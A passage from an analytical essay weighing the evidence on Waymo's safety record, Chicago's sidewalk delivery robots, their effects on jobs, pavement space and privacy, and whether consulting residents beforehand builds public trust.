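Waymo's strongest argument is its safety record. From its own comparisons, the company claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer that injure a pedestrian. The state's crash dashboard lists Waymo vehicles in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California between January and 19 November 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Critics can point to that figure, but it mostly reflects how many of the state's driverless cars belong to Waymo, and it counts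 crashes regardless of who caused them.

Crash rates are more informative than crash counts. An analysis of federal data in the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. A resident may reasonably care about both numbers, because more cars can cause more crashes on a street even as each car gets safer.

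The freeway order is also consistent with a good average safety record. A car could be much safer than a human driver over millions of miles of city streets and still be unacceptable near road workers. The department might have left those workers exposed if it had looked only at the average, or banned a service that prevents injuries elsewhere if it had looked only at the video of the Interstate 280 incident.

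Delivery companies rely more on the claim that their robots replace car trips. Alexander Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ Chicago that without the robot, a customer's burrito would arrive "in a car or a truck or something else". NJDOT BPRC cites a study in which adding robots cut delivery costs by up to 57% and energy use by up to 42%. Those best-case figures don't show what happened in Chicago. The city promised to assess whether robots could replace vehicle trips, and its findings would be far more useful to the council in 2027.

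Serve's head of government affairs, Yariel Diaz, weakened the company's argument by describing the robots as suited to deliveries of up to a mile and a half that are not worth a human driver's time. If drivers don't want those trips, many of the robots' deliveries may replace a walk to the restaurant or a meal the customer would have cooked, rather than a car trip.

The same uncertainty affects the residents' argument about jobs, because a robot takes paid work from a driver only if it replaces a trip the driver would have made. So the companies can't easily claim the full saving in car traffic while denying any loss of work, unless the work moves to people who supervise and repair the robots. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, whose members include delivery drivers, expects a "massive" human impact if the robots spread across the country, while Serve's chief executive hopes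 his company will create jobs. Both have an obvious interest in the matter, and neither offers figures.

Complaints about space have better support. The video studies found that people do step aside for robots, often without thinking. Disabled pedestrians may be unable to. But Chicago has no figure for how often problems occur. Robertson's petition has an optional field for describing incidents, and the reports range from blocked pavements to collisions with infrastructure. They show what kinds of problem occur, but not how many deliveries pass without one.

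The main evidence about surveillance so far is a pair of untested allegations. The two Chicago customers claim that cameras and laser sensors measured their faces and hands without the written notice and consent that Illinois law requires. According to Antena 3's *Roboții livratori sunt acuzați că scanează fețele clienților*, a Romanian report relaying the Associated Press, the suits also allege that the companies keep recordings to train AI systems and that Coco shared data with OpenAI and others. Both companies deny collecting biometric data. Coco says it shares only navigation data, such as hazard warnings for an app used by blind pedestrians.

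Both men also say they never asked for a robot. Diaz had told Chicagoans that robot delivery was "an option for the consumer" and "not a mandate". Whatever the court decides, a company could ask customers for consent through their accounts, but the city would have to use the permit to limit recording of passers-by, who have no accounts.

### Trust, and whether asking first increases it

Starship's Danny Pass argues that people need time to get used to sharing a pavement with robots, and says the robots have become part of everyday life in many places since 2018. This may well be true of some towns. Robertson, by contrast, first thought the robots were futuristic and later came to campaign against them, but one man's experience is weak evidence of opinion across a city.

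Most surveys of trust in autonomous machines are about cars. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers that lobbies for stricter rules, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 85% said the same about driverless trucks. Minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, according to 61%. This last result supports the group's lobbying, but it may still be accurate.

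The California State Assembly briefing also cites a survey by SafeTREC, a road safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In San Francisco, 72.5% of people who rode in autonomous vehicles trusted the vehicles' safety, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. The briefing does not name the survey's funder.

Riding in driverless cars may make people trust them, but people who already trust the cars are also more likely to ride in one, and riders receive a service in return for the risk. Pedestrians in San Francisco have had years to get used to the cars, but only about half trust them. To find out whether trust grows with familiarity, researchers would have to survey the same people before the machines arrived and again a year or two later.

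There is even less evidence on whether informing and consulting people beforehand makes them more accepting. Pittsburgh held ten public events about its Kiwibots, and people on the street still had false ideas about what the robots were for. Glendale's robots arrived without warning, which clearly annoyed the council, but it still approved a pilot. In the 1st Ward, consultation was followed by a refusal. These places differed in too many other ways for anyone to tell what effect consultation had.

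A city could test the question quite cheaply. When a company expands into a dozen similar neighbourhoods, officials could randomly choose half to receive a notice saying who operates the robots, what they are for, what they record and whom to call, followed by a meeting. They could then compare complaints, vandalism and survey answers in the two groups before giving the other half the same information a few months later. The survey would need a random sample of residents, which the 1st Ward survey did not use.

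Acceptance shouldn't be the only measure of success. If residents learn a robot's purpose, dislike it and persuade their alderman to keep the robot out, the consultation has given them some control over it. A company might count that as a failure, but residents are entitled to say no. The notice is useful only if the city sends it while their response can still change the permit, not two years after the vote.
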